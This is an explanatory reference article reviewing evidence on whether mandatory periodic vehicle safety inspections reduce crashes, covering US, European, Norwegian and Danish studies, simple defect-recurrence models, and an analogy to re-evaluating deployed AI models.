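# Does mandatory periodic re-inspection of deployed systems improve safety?

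## What is periodic re-inspection, and how is it supposed to prevent harm?

Periodic inspection is a mandatory check of a system already in use, repeated at fixed intervals. Many governments, for example, make car owners bring their cars to a test station every year or two. Some laws and proposals would similarly require someone to test each artificial intelligence model at set intervals after its release, in case it has degraded or changed. *AI Maintenance*, a paper by the IBM researchers Chen and Das (2023), asks why AI should be any different from cars, which need regular inspection, maintenance and continuous monitoring. The question assumes that inspection works for cars, but researchers have been testing that assumption since the 1970s, and the evidence for it is weaker than the question implies.

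Chen and Das compare car inspection with model inspection term by term. A car's user manual corresponds to a model's specification, and the collision test to the developer's own assessment before release. The mechanical and electrical inspection corresponds to debugging and penetration testing, in which friendly attackers try to break the system. Repair means fixing the model and certifying it again. Some pairs are more fanciful, such as winter tyres for "hardening" a model against attack. Chen and Das focus throughout on robustness, which is how a model performs on inputs unlike its training data or built to fool it, rather than its average score on an ordinary test. They want models re-inspected repeatedly because "a model can be fixed but broken again later", which they liken to wear and fatigue in car parts.

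The analogy is weakest here. A brake pad loses material at every stop, and mechanics know roughly how long one lasts. Developers freeze a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, when they deploy it, as Chen and Das themselves explain. The model therefore doesn't wear down. Instead, the data that reaches it changes, people try different attacks on it, or its provider swaps in a new version, and none of these changes follows a fixed schedule.

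### Approval before use and checks during use

Governments can test a product before anyone uses it, once it is in use, or both. US federal safety standards apply before use, binding the manufacturers of new cars. They cover features such as airbags, child-seat anchors and crashworthiness, but not the tread on a six-year-old tyre. After a car leaves the assembly line, its condition depends on where people drive it and how well they maintain it, according to *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (2023). Inspection during use is meant to check that condition.

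A check during use also needs a rule about when it happens, and there are four main options.

Under Pennsylvania's periodic inspection rule, most cars need a new sticker every year. The AI equivalent would be a rule that a bank re-test its lending model each January, even if no one had changed it. A fixed date is easy to administer, but the owner also knows exactly when the inspection is due and can prepare the car just for that.

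Random inspection removes that advantage because the inspected party cannot predict the timing or the target. EU law requires member states to carry out roadside inspections of heavy vehicles in addition to periodic tests, according to the Council of the EU. The nearest AI example involves driverless trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026) describes a system that will let enforcement agencies verify inspection information about trucks from the developer Kodiak, then decide whether a truck may bypass a roadside screening site. The match is loose, since a truck allowed to bypass the site is not stopped at all. A closer match would be a regulator using an ordinary customer account to query a served model (one that a provider runs and customers reach only by name over the internet) on unannounced days.

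A change-triggered check follows a specific event rather than a fixed schedule. According to the Vermont Legislative Research Service's *State Motor Vehicle Safety Inspections and Emissions Testing* (2026), Maryland requires a safety inspection only when someone buys a used car or transfers its title. Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky and Nebraska require one only when an owner first registers a car from another state. For AI, Chen and Das propose that each time an inspector repairs a model, the inspector run the same checklist again before returning it.

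Continuous monitoring leaves no gap between checks long enough to matter. New American cars have sensors that monitor tyre pressure this way. Chen and Das describe software that continuously tracks a deployed model's performance and raises an alert when performance drops sharply or something anomalous happens. Monitors can fail too. For *Vehicle Safety Inspections* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed inspection officials in 15 states. One state had required working tyre-pressure sensors but dropped the rule because the sensors often malfunctioned and an inspector could check the tyres directly.

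### What a car inspection covers, and where it came from

PennDOT's *Safety Inspection Program Frequently Asked Questions for Consumers*, from Pennsylvania's transportation department, gives a typical and fairly long list of what mechanics check. They inspect the parts that steer, stop and carry the car: suspension, steering, brakes, tyres and wheels. They also inspect the parts that help the driver see and warn others, including the lights and electrical systems, glass, mirrors, washer, defroster, wipers, horn and warning devices. The other items are the fuel system, exhaust, speedometer, odometer, body and chassis. In 42 counties, mechanics also look for emissions equipment that has been removed or tampered with on most cars. Some of these items affect crash risk far more directly than others, and a faulty odometer seems unlikely to cause a crash.

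Private garages do nearly all of these inspections. GAO counted about 17,000 licensed stations in Pennsylvania, and among the states with inspections, only Delaware ran its own stations. Federal criteria cover a few vehicle systems. A tyre, for instance, must have at least 2/32 of an inch of tread (about 1.6 millimetres). Each state decides what counts as a failure for the other systems.

Massachusetts started a voluntary vehicle inspection scheme in 1926, and Pennsylvania made inspection mandatory in 1929. Other states followed at their own pace until 1967. That year, the federal Department of Transportation issued a standard for state inspection schemes and gained the power to withhold 10 percent of federal highway money from states that did not comply. GAO lists eleven states that began inspecting between 1967 and 1969. In 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),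 the federal road-safety regulator, added standards for vehicles in use, intending every state to inspect.

Federal pressure on states to inspect vehicles eased in 1976, though accounts differ on how. GAO says Congress limited the power to withhold highway money. According to *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities*, the regulator weakened its 1973 standards after the states objected. Both may well have happened. At the peak, 31 states and the District of Columbia had inspection programs. Ten of those 32 programs had ended by 1982, including seven of the eleven that had started in 1967–69. By 2015, Missouri's was the only one of the eleven still running. The threat of losing highway money seems to have been a large part of why states had adopted inspections.

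GAO found that 16 states still required vehicle safety inspections in July 2015, and the 2023 study of road deaths counted 15. Texas dropped the requirement for non-commercial vehicles on 1 January 2025 (Texas Department of Public Safety, *Vehicle Safety Inspection Program Changes Now in Effect*, 2025). With New Hampshire and Louisiana also abandoning it, the count is now about a dozen.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/45/EU* (2014) sets a minimum testing schedule across the European Union. Cars must have their first test within four years of registration and another at least every two years after that. A later package of proposals would require annual tests for cars more than ten years old. According to the Council of the EU, most national ministers thought that several points in the package, including this one, struck the wrong balance between costs and benefits.

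### From a worn brake to a crash that does not happen

Officials have given two purposes for inspection, safer vehicles and fewer accidents, and a scheme can achieve the first without the second. An official who testified to the Pennsylvania General Assembly (1981) quoted a manual on periodic inspection, which gave the aim as making it more likely that every vehicle is "properly equipped and is being maintained in reasonably safe working order". The official said Pennsylvania's own purpose was to reduce accidents caused by defective vehicles, and argued that the state's inspections, then twice a year, cost citizens more than they gained. PennDOT now claims both benefits, telling drivers in its *Safety Inspection Program* that inspections can prevent breakdowns on the highway and crashes that injure or kill.

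For vehicle inspection to prevent crashes, five things have to happen in order: a defect such as a worn brake arises, the inspection finds it, someone repairs it, people spend less time driving with defects, and fewer of them crash as a result. Re-evaluation, which means testing an AI model again after release, depends on the same sequence, with a failed test in place of the worn brake and some other harm in place of the crash.

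Inspections find defects in many cars. More than 529,000 vehicles in Pennsylvania failed inspection in 2014 and needed repairs to pass. Virginia's inspectors found safety problems in over 1.4 million vehicles that year, half of them in the brakes. Inspection helps less when defects are rare, which is why some states exempt newer cars. It also helps less when defects appear without warning, such as a tyre punctured by a nail the day after an annual test.

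Finding the defect is less certain. The detection rate, which is the probability that an inspection finds a defect that is present, depends on how thoroughly the mechanic inspects the car. A 2008 evaluation for North Carolina's legislature, cited by GAO, reported that a proper inspection should take 15 to 30 minutes but that the state's inspections averaged five. Officials in a state that had abolished its scheme told GAO that some mechanics had issued stickers without properly inspecting the car because other work paid better. Inspectors also need to agree on what counts as a defect. When GAO asked about brake lights made of many small diodes, five states passed a light with half of its diodes working, one required 70 percent and three required all of them. The federal inspection criteria did not cover newer equipment because NHTSA had last updated them in 1979, before anti-lock brakes became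 common.

A Pennsylvania garage certifies a car only once the required work is complete, but this gives the owner a reason to repair the car only if driving without a sticker has consequences. New Hampshire's scheme effectively ended in January 2026, when state police stopped enforcing the rule against expired stickers, even though federal regulators had not yet approved the withdrawal (DeWitt, 2026, *At Zeldin Visit, New Hampshire Republicans Celebrate End of Vehicle Inspections*). Louisiana's requirement formally lasts until 1 January 2027, but its state police already have orders not to write tickets (Gallinaro, 2026, *Louisiana State Police instructed not to issue tickets*). When garages both inspect and repair cars, they may also have a reason to misreport the results. Some state officials worried about stations selling unnecessary work, and others about stations passing cars that should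 have failed.

How much time a repair saves is partly arithmetic. Suppose that defects arise at a steady rate, that owners never fix one unprompted, and that each inspection has the same independent chance *p* of finding a given defect. If inspections come at intervals of length *T*, a defect waits half an interval on average for its first inspection, plus a full interval for each inspection that misses it. The expected number of misses is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so the average life of a defect is

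*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

If owners repair defects only when an inspector finds them, annual inspections with perfect detection leave a defect unrepaired for six months on average. If inspectors find only half of the defects, the average rises to eighteen months. Inspecting every six months at that same detection rate would lower it to nine months, so the state would do better to keep the annual schedule and inspect properly. In practice, owners fix some defects unprompted, particularly grinding brakes, and inspection deserves credit only for the time it saves beyond that. If most drivers already maintain their cars, the saving could be small.

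The last link, from fewer defects to fewer crashes, fails if the attributable share (the fraction of accidents that would not have happened without the defects an inspection looks for) is small. It can also fail through risk compensation, which means people taking more risks because they believe their equipment has become safer. For example, a driver with bad brakes may leave long gaps in traffic, then stop doing so once the brakes are fixed.

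A high failure rate shows that defects exist and that inspectors find some of them, but it doesn't show whether inspection prevented any crashes. Yet officials from nine states cited their failure rates to GAO as evidence that inspection was effective.

### Why the best test is a randomised trial

The obvious way to test the whole sequence is to compare the crash rates of inspected and uninspected cars. An early pilot scheme in Huntsville, Alabama, allowed this comparison between 8,500 vehicles inspected in 1975 or 1976 and 51,000 uninspected ones. The inspected vehicles had a 9.1 percent lower accident rate, though differences between the owners may explain some or all of the gap.

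A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 careful drivers, of whom 4% crash each year, and 1,000 careless drivers, of whom 8% crash. Suppose also that inspection has no effect on crashes, but 800 of the careful drivers and only 200 of the careless ones get their cars inspected. The inspected group will have 48 crashes a year, and the uninspected group, which is the same size, will have 72. The inspected group has a third fewer crashes only because more of its drivers are careful.

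This is confounding, where the compared groups differ in some way other than inspection that could explain a difference in their accidents. Confounding can also hide a real benefit, for instance if inspectors target the oldest cars. Researchers can adjust for age, mileage and anything else they have on record, but carefulness is hard to record. Comparing whole states has the same problem, because a state with inspections may also have different roads, weather or policing. Following one state before and after a repeal removes some of those differences, though a new traffic law in the same years can still affect the number of accidents.

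A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning cars to inspection at random. In the example above, a coin toss would put about 500 careful and 500 careless drivers in each group, and each would have about 60 crashes. Random assignment also balances the groups on characteristics nobody thought to measure, and the balance improves as the groups get larger. Small trials can still miss a real effect, because crashes are rare and chance alone will produce some difference between the groups.

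Norway ran a large trial of periodic vehicle inspection in the late 1980s. Stein Fosser assigned more than 200,000 vehicles to three groups: one inspected every year, one inspected once in three years, and a control group subject only to Norway's existing random inspections. Because the control cars could still be inspected at random, the trial could measure what periodic inspection adds to random inspection, but not what it would achieve in a country with no inspections.

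## How much harm could a periodic inspection prevent?

A vehicle inspection can only prevent crashes that defects would have caused. If defects cause 3% of crashes, a flawless daily inspection of every car would prevent at most 3%. An annual inspection would prevent fewer, because new defects appear between tests. Effects this small are hard to measure. A trial would need roughly 77,000 crashes in each group to tell a 1% difference from chance, but Norway's trial had a little over 200,000 vehicles in total.

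### The share of crashes that defects cause

In the United States, GAO estimated that component failure was a factor in about 2 to 7% of crashes. The lower figure comes from a national sample of police reports for 2009–2013, where the most common failures involved tyres, brakes and steering. The higher figure, 6.8%, comes from a federal survey of more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007, whose researchers examined the vehicles more thoroughly than police usually can.

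For Britain, Cuerden, Edwards and Pittman (2011) settled on 3% in *Effect of vehicle defects in road accidents*, by judgement rather than measurement. Police had recorded a vehicle defect in about 2% of injury accidents in 2009. In a separate project, investigators went to crash scenes and found that about 2.5% of the vehicles had a defect that the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test, might have caught. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since one counts accidents and the other counts vehicles. They chose a higher number because they knew that both sources missed some defects, though not how many. They also plotted results for 1.5% and 6%, which better shows the uncertainty.

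New Zealand's figure is close to Britain's. The Ministry of Transport's *Final Land Transport Rule* (2026) reports over 23,000 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone between 2015 and 2024. Vehicle defects were recorded in about 820 of them, or 3.5%.

Older estimates are often higher. A British minister told Parliament that defects had been a major factor in 8.5% of the accidents in an early-1970s study (Hansard, 1982). *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries* (Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates from 3% to 19% in developed countries and up to 27% in developing ones. Cars have become more reliable since the older studies, which may explain part of the difference. Definitions also vary. A Finnish estimate of 23%, for instance, includes defects that did not cause the crash but made the damage or injuries worse, a harm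 that a seat-belt check might prevent.

Police reports probably miss many defects, because an officer at the roadside has witnesses to interview and can't take the brakes apart. In *Relationship between vehicle defects checked in roadworthiness inspections and those identified*, Edwards and Hemans (2024) asked a collision investigator with over thirty years' experience to consider each defect that EU law classes as dangerous and rate, from 0 to 5, how likely someone would be to identify it after a crash to which it had contributed. By these ratings, a police officer at the scene would identify about half of the defects, including 38% of the brake defects and 60% of the tyre defects. A specialist with a garage and test equipment would identify 88%.

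Taken at face value, this would roughly double the police figure for Britain, from 2% to 4%. But the percentages are shares of defect types, not of crashes, and a few common types could account for most of the real total. One person made the ratings, and CITA, an international association of vehicle inspection bodies, commissioned the work.

Closer examination creates the opposite problem, because it also finds defects that had nothing to do with the crash. About 40% of British vehicles failed their initial MOT in 2009, and more than a quarter of the faults in cars and light vans concerned lights and signals. Pass rates have improved since, according to the RAC Foundation's *MOT data reveals extent of unroadworthy vehicles* (2024), but faults this common will be present in many crashes by coincidence. If 5% of cars had a defect with no effect on safety, about 10% of two-car crashes would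 still involve at least one car with that defect.

A dangerous defect doesn't cause every crash in which it is present. If a defect doubles a car's risk of crashing, half of the crashes involving cars with that defect would have happened anyway. The 6.8% in the American survey includes failures that were present but didn't cause the crash. If those failures typically doubled the risk, the share attributable to them would be about 3.4%.

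Politicians do not always distinguish between crashes that involve a defect and crashes that a defect helped cause. The New Zealand National Party's *WoF and CoF A changes to save Kiwis billions* (2026), which announced less frequent inspections, said that defects "contribute to" 3.5% of crashes involving death or serious injury. Two months earlier, officials had told the minister in the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Review of Warrant of Fitness and Certificate of Fitness A Requirements* (2026) that their modelling counted every crash with a defect, although they had no evidence that the defects had caused or contributed to the crashes. They described this choice as deliberately cautious because it may overstate how useful inspections are.

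Counting only crashes with no other cause would be just as wrong. If a driver braked late and the brakes were also worn, fixing the brakes might have been enough to prevent the crash. At the British crash scenes, investigators judged a vehicle factor very likely in 4.7% of accidents, but it was the only factor in 0.6%.

The measured share may also be too low because it leaves out any crashes that inspections had already prevented. Britain tested most cars every year, and New Zealand tested them every year or every six months. Without inspections, the share would presumably be higher, but it isn't clear by how much. In New Jersey and Oklahoma, GAO found that component failures stayed at around 2 to 3% of crashes after the states stopped inspecting, though police reports may be too crude to show a modest change.

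A share of about 3% is a reasonable working figure for a rich country, and anything from 1% to 7% is plausible.

### How quickly defects come back after a test

The next step is to estimate how much an inspection reduces the time that cars spend with defects, using a deliberately simple model developed for this reference. At any moment, a car either has a defect or does not. Sound cars develop defects at rate λ per year, and owners fix defects unprompted at rate μ per year. (The formula in the previous section assumed no unprompted repairs.) Without inspections, the fraction of cars with defects settles at λ/(λ + μ), where new defects balance repairs.

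Now suppose that a perfect inspection clears every defect. Writing *k* for λ + μ, the fraction of cars with a defect after a further time *t* is

(λ/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)).

The fraction starts at zero and climbs back towards its old level, quickly if *k* is large and slowly if it is small. Averaging it over an inspection interval *T*, and comparing the average with λ/*k*, gives the fraction of defective time that the inspections remove:

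(1 − e^(−*kT*))/(*kT*).

Real inspectors miss things. Let *s* be the detection rate, and let *d* be the proportional drop in defects, compared with an uninspected fleet, just after a test. By the next test the drop has shrunk to *d*e^(−*kT*), and the inspector then leaves a fraction 1 − *s* of the defects in place. Once the cycle has settled down, *d* must satisfy

*d* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*e^(−*kT*)).

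Solving this gives *d* = *s*/(1 − (1 − *s*)e^(−*kT*)), and multiplying the earlier formula by *d* gives the fraction of defective time that imperfect inspections remove.

For example, *k* would be 2 per year if a sound car developed a defect about once in five years (λ = 0.2) and its owner took nearly seven months on average to fix it (μ = 1.8). Without inspections, 10% of cars would then have a defect at any given time. Perfect annual inspections would cut the time cars spend with defects by 43%, lowering that share to 5.7%. If defects would cause 3% of crashes without inspections, these inspections would prevent 1.3% of all crashes.

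In this example, an inspection every two years that finds every defect would remove 25% of defective time and prevent 0.7% of crashes. An annual inspection would do better even if it found only 70% of defects, removing 32% of defective time and preventing 0.9% of crashes.

The results depend heavily on *k*. The table gives the percentage of defective time removed and, in brackets, the percentage of all crashes prevented, again for a 3% share.

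| *k* per year | Annual, perfect | Every two years, perfect | Annual, 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% (2.4%) | 63% (1.9%) | 67% (2.0%) |
| 2 | 43% (1.3%) | 25% (0.7%) | 32% (0.9%) |
| 12 | 8% (0.2%) | 4% (0.1%) | 6% (0.2%) |

The bottom row describes defects that owners fix within about a month, such as grinding brakes. An annual inspection does little about these, because most appear and are fixed between tests. The top row describes defects that arise rarely and that owners seldom notice, such as a dead brake light. A good scheme would therefore concentrate on dangerous faults that the driver can't see, hear or feel.

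Nobody seems to know what *k* is for real cars. Cuerden and colleagues knew how many vehicles failed each annual test, but not when in the year the faults had appeared. They considered two possibilities, that defects build up steadily or that most appear shortly before the next test. The second would make longer intervals between tests more harmful than in the model. A brake that wears out in month eleven is dangerous for one month if tests are annual, but for thirteen months if they are every two years.

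The model also assumes that owners bring every car in for inspection. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport counted 1,540 light vehicles with faults in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 29% had no inspection certificate or an unknown status. Requiring more frequent inspections won't help with cars whose owners skip them.

Owners' habits may also change with the schedule. Cuerden and colleagues divide owners into "pullers", who look after their cars anyway, and "pushers", who wait for a warning light, a breakdown or the MOT. If a compulsory test encourages owners to put off repairs until it is due, μ falls and inspection achieves less than the formula implies. If a government requires tests less often, some owners will arrange their own checks. In 2012, New Zealand officials estimated that these checks would reduce the safety cost of less frequent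 inspections by 26 to 28%, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Land Transport Rules Reform Package Proactive Release*.

The same New Zealand analysis allows a rough check of the model. In the model, with *k* = 2 and perfect inspections, a car is more than five times as likely to have a defect twelve months after its test as it is one month after. Crashes involving defective cars should therefore become much more common as the next test approaches. The ministry's analysts matched crashes from 2015 to 2024 with inspection records and found that, relative to other crashes, those involving inspectable faults became only slightly more common with each week since the last inspection. Harmless defects can't explain this, since they should also be cleared at inspection and build up again afterwards. It seems more likely that inspectors miss many defects, that owners fix most faults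 fairly soon anyway, or that police records are too noisy to show the trend. If either of the first two is right, the 43% in the example is too high.

Correcting for existing inspections raises the estimate, because Britain's 3% is the share with annual tests already in place. If those tests were perfect and *k* were 2, the share without them would be about 5.2%, and the tests would be preventing about 2.2% of crashes instead of 1.3%. Switching to a test every two years would then add about 1,600 injury accidents a year at 2009 levels.

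Cuerden and colleagues estimated that a similar change, with the first test at four years and another every two years after that, would cause 1,200 to 2,200 extra accidents. They assumed that accidents due to defects rise in proportion to the MOT failure rate. For the low estimate, they assumed that half of the owners whose cars would have failed a cancelled test would get the faults fixed anyway, and for the high estimate that none would. Both calculations start from the same guess of 3%, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

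### Which failures suit a fixed schedule

In the model, a ten-year-old car is no more likely to develop a defect than a new one. Aircraft engineers once assumed instead that every part wears out at a certain age and that mechanics should overhaul it before then. Nowlan and Heap (1978) tested this assumption against United Airlines' maintenance records in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a report for the US Department of Defense. For each type of component, they plotted the probability that an item that had survived to a given age would fail soon afterwards, and the curves had six shapes.

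| How the chance of failure changes with age | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High at first, then steady, then rising sharply (the "bathtub" curve) | 4% |
| Steady, then rising sharply | 2% |
| Rising gradually, with no distinct wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then rising quickly to a steady level | 7% |
| Steady throughout | 14% |
| High at first, then falling to a steady level | 68% |

Only the items in the top three rows, 11% of the total, wore out with age, and for nearly half of those the chance of failure rose gradually, with no obvious age at which to set a limit. An age limit made little sense for the other 89%. Replacing an old part gains nothing if it is no more likely to fail than a newer one, and if new parts fail more often, as in the last row, replacing a sound old part raises the risk of failure for a while. Nowlan and Heap concluded that a policy based only on a maximum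 operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate" (quoted in WBDG, an online guide to building design).

This result is about scheduled overhaul, not scheduled inspection. In an overhaul, mechanics rework or replace a part at a fixed age whatever its condition, while in an inspection they look for signs that it has started to fail and leave it alone if they find none. Inspection can work even for failures that occur at any age. For example, a crack might start in a new part or an old one, but a mechanic who looks at the right time can find it before the part breaks. Nowlan and Heap's four types of maintenance task include two kinds of inspection, one for failures that are developing and one for failures that have already happened without the crew noticing. Car inspections do both, since they check for worn tyres and dead brake lights. The 11% finding is therefore an argument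 against making every owner replace their brakes at 50,000 miles, but not against requiring brake inspections.

One objection is that airliner parts are unlike most equipment. Airlines maintain them intensively and may retire some before they are old enough to wear out, and many are complex assemblies that can fail in dozens of ways. Simple parts are more likely to wear out with age, and Nowlan and Heap's own examples include tyres and brake pads, which are among the main things a car inspector checks. Whole cars also get worse with age. In 2009, the initial MOT failure rate for British cars and light vans was 21% at three years old and 56% at thirteen.

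Evidence from other equipment partly answers the objection. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* compares the United Airlines results with a 1973 study by Broberg and a 1982 US Navy study, and reports that the bathtub curve fitted only 3 to 4% of items in each. Most of the submarine components in the Navy's later analysis also showed no relation between age and reliability, but that finding depends on the analysts' thresholds. They ignored any increase in the failure rate of up to 0.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, a part would take 33 years to go from a 10% annual chance of failure to 20%. They also required age to explain at least a tenth of the variation. A stricter definition of "no wear-out" would have put more components in the ageing group. It still seems sound to conclude that many parts don't have a wear-out age, but the exact 11% shouldn't be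 applied to cars.

How much warning a failure gives matters more for inspection than age does. Maintenance engineers call the time from the first detectable sign to the failure the P-F interval, for "potential failure" and "functional failure". Reliabilityweb's *RCM* gives the usual rule that inspections must be closer together than this interval, which must also be reasonably consistent and long enough to be useful. If the warning period varies from two days to two years, no fixed schedule will be both safe and cheap.

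Suppose a brake part shows visible damage for three months before it fails. An annual inspection will fall within those three months only a quarter of the time, so even a perfect inspector will miss three failures in four. Inspecting every six weeks would give the inspector two chances to find the damage. If each inspection independently has a 70% chance of finding it, the inspector would catch 91% of these failures. The owner also needs time to get the repair done, so the interval between inspections has to be somewhat shorter than the period when damage is visible.

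Tyres account for 41% of the defects in New Zealand's crash data, according to the country's Ministry of Transport, and they can fail gradually or suddenly. Tread wears down over many months, so an annual check can catch it, but a puncture gives little or no warning. About 1% of the vehicles at the British crash scenes had lost tyre pressure rapidly beforehand, and investigators couldn't tell whether a defect or a puncture was the cause.

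In April 2015, after investigating brake lines that failed because road salt had rusted them, NHTSA advised owners of cars from model year 2007 or earlier in cold-weather states to have a mechanic inspect the brake lines at least twice a year. According to GAO, even the strictest state inspected cars less often than that, and NHTSA had not sent the advice directly to the states that ran inspections.

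## What have studies of individual vehicles found?

Stein Fosser's Norwegian trial, which ran from 1986 to 1990, was the only experiment on periodic vehicle inspection that Martín-delosReyes and colleagues could find in 2021. Fosser could run it because Norway inspected so few cars. *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*, Berger's French review of the research, reports that state inspectors made 150,000 periodic checks in 1989, covering about a tenth of the country's vehicles, and 285,000 roadside checks. Some owners waited up to ten years for either kind of check, so leaving a large group of cars out of periodic inspection for a few years was not unusual.

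### The Norwegian trial

Fosser randomly assigned cars first registered between 1978 and 1980 to three groups: 46,000 to annual inspection, 46,000 to a single inspection in 1986, and 112,000 to roadside checks only. Insurance companies supplied four years of accident records.

The three groups did not differ significantly in accident rate or in accident severity, which Fosser measured by the cost of repairing the car. The inspected cars were in better technical condition than the uninspected cars, yet Fosser concluded that periodic inspection had no preventive effect on cars' condition in a country that also had roadside checks. These statements are hard to reconcile, but perhaps inspectors got existing faults repaired while owners did not maintain their cars any better between inspections.

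With groups this large, Fosser could detect differences of more than about 3%, according to Berger. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose there are 0.05 accidents per car each year, about the rate in later Norwegian insurance data. Over four years, the cars inspected annually would have about 9,200 accidents and the control cars about 22,400. The standard error of the proportional difference between their rates is then

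√(1/9,200 + 1/22,400) ≈ 1.2%.

If there were no real effect, the gap would be within about 2.4% in 95% of trials, so only a larger gap would count as statistically significant. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of about 3.5%.

The null result is therefore good evidence against large benefits, but weak evidence against the benefits that inspection could plausibly have. In the previous section's model, if defects cause 3% of crashes, perfect annual inspections prevent 0.2% to 2.4% of all crashes. Fosser's trial would probably have missed most effects in this range and had only an even chance of detecting the largest. If defects caused 7% of crashes and owners rarely fixed them unprompted, the model gives a reduction of about 5.5%, which the trial should have detected.

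An effect too small for the trial to detect could still matter. In New Zealand, for example, preventing 1% of the crashes that kill or seriously injure someone would mean about 23 fewer such crashes a year.

The roadside checks reached up to 20% of vehicles each year. If every car had a 20% chance of being checked each year, independent of earlier checks, about 59% of the control cars would have had at least one check in four years. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues suggest that the checks may have diluted any benefit of periodic inspection.

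Roadside inspections probably had only a modest direct effect on the measurable benefit of annual inspections. If roadside inspectors cleared every defect from a fifth of cars each year, that benefit would shrink by about 15% in the same model with *k* = 2. The threat of a roadside check could reduce the benefit more if it made owners in all three groups maintain their cars.

The cars in the trial were about 7 to 11 years old, so the results may not apply to newer or much older ones. Old cars have more defects, so inspection was more likely to help these cars than nearly new ones.

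Some cars also missed their assigned inspections. According to Berger, Fosser argued that these cases were too few and too random to bias the result. They would still have made the measured effect slightly smaller. For example, if a tenth of the cars in the annual group had skipped every inspection, the measured effect would have been about a tenth smaller.

Owners also knew whether inspectors had checked their cars. This would be a serious flaw in a drug trial, because patients who expect to feel better often report that they do. It matters less here because owners would also know about inspections under a real law, and their response is part of the law's effect.

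### Fewer defects, but no fewer crashes

Norway still introduced more frequent periodic inspection a few years later, after a treaty gave it access to the EU's internal market. Cars then needed a test every two years from their fourth year. By 2005 inspectors were testing 1,076,000 of the country's 2,458,000 cars. The head of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, where Fosser had worked, later told the newspaper Aftenposten that researchers had known from the start that the new tests wouldn't have much effect on accident risk (reported by News in English).

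Peter Christensen and Rune Elvik, from the same institute, published a study of the new scheme in 2007. They matched the 1998–2002 inspection records of 253,098 cars with accident claims from Norway's largest motor insurer. In the year before a car's first inspection, a defect was associated with a 3% higher accident rate. They then checked whether inspections led to repairs, and found far fewer defects afterwards.

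Accidents should therefore have fallen slightly, but they didn't. For cars with one inspection, the accident rate was 2.6% higher afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from −0.7% to 6.0%. For cars with two inspections it was 8.4% higher (3.9% to 13.2%), and for cars with three it was 4.0% higher (−23.6% to 41.5%).

The expected reduction in accidents was very small. About 40% of cars failed their initial British test in 2009. If that share of cars had a defect, and being defective raised a car's accident rate by 3%, removing every defect would prevent only about 1.2% of accidents. A fall of that size lies just outside the confidence interval for cars with one inspection, so the first result only weakly contradicts the link between defects and accidents.

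The 8.4% rise is harder to explain, but inspection probably did not cause all of it. A before-and-after study has no control group to show what would have happened without inspection, and every car is older after its inspection than before. *Road safety benefits of vehicle roadworthiness inspections in New Zealand and Victoria* (Keall, Stephan and colleagues, 2012) found that crash risk in New Zealand rose by 7.8% with each year of a car's age, so incomplete adjustment for age could produce a rise of this size.

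Keall and colleagues also pointed out that a car written off in a crash never reaches its next inspection, so its crash may be missing from the "before" period. For example, if one crash in twenty destroys the car, the crash rate will appear to rise by about 5% after inspection even if the true rate has not changed. They thought this bias would be smaller in the Norwegian data, where most accidents probably damaged only property.

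Christensen and Elvik suggested that owners who neglect their cars may also drive less safely. If so, part of the 3% excess came from the drivers and would remain after a mechanic fixed the cars. They also suggested risk compensation, but called both explanations speculation.

### Crash risk and the time since the last inspection

If inspections prevent crashes by getting defects fixed, crash risk should rise with the time since a vehicle's last inspection. Researchers can look for this rise without an uninspected control group. They can also avoid comparing careful owners with careless ones, as long as all owners follow the same schedule.

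The largest study of individual vehicles comes from Denmark, where cars need a test at four years old and every two years after that. Olesen, Øhlenschlæger and colleagues (2023), in *Effekten af periodisk syn på ulykkesrisikoen*, matched each of 72,089 cars that had crashed between 2009 and 2017 with up to five cars of the same age, make and weight that had not crashed, giving 353,733 controls. They compared how long before the crash date each car had last been inspected, adjusting for the odometer reading and any brake defects at that inspection.

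The table shows their results for cars, compared with cars inspected within the previous 90 days. Because crashes are rare, an odds ratio of 1.02 means roughly a 2% higher risk of crashing.

| Time since inspection | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | 1.03 | 1.00–1.06 |
| 6–12 months | 1.02 | 0.99–1.05 |
| 12–18 months | 1.02 | 0.99–1.05 |
| 18–24 months | 1.02 | 0.99–1.05 |

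Taken together, the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.43), and the researchers found no distinct effect for cars over ten years old. They also found no significant association for vans, lorries or buses, but had too few of these to draw firm conclusions. They concluded that defects have a negligible effect on crash risk among vehicles that follow the inspection schedule.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. If defects would cause 3% of crashes without inspections, and inspections are perfect, the previous section's model with *k* = 2 predicts a risk about 1% higher at 3–6 months and about 2% higher from then on. The Danish estimates fit this prediction about as well as they fit no effect. However, all four figures use the same reference group, so an unusually low number of crashes among recently inspected cars would raise them all. Olesen and colleagues had enough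 data to detect a 3% effect, but not to distinguish a 2% effect from zero.

Missing data could also have affected the result. Police had not recorded a usable registration number for 32% of the vehicles in crashes, some of them foreign. If the missing cars had the same mix of inspection dates as the others, their absence mainly makes the estimate less precise. If every missing car had gone more than six months without an inspection, such cars would have a 70% higher risk than recently inspected ones. The researchers call this worst case unrealistic, and it's hard to see why police would miss only those cars. The Norwegian data were also incomplete. Fosser's four insurers covered 80 to 90% of the market, and Christensen and Elvik's single insurer covered about 30%.

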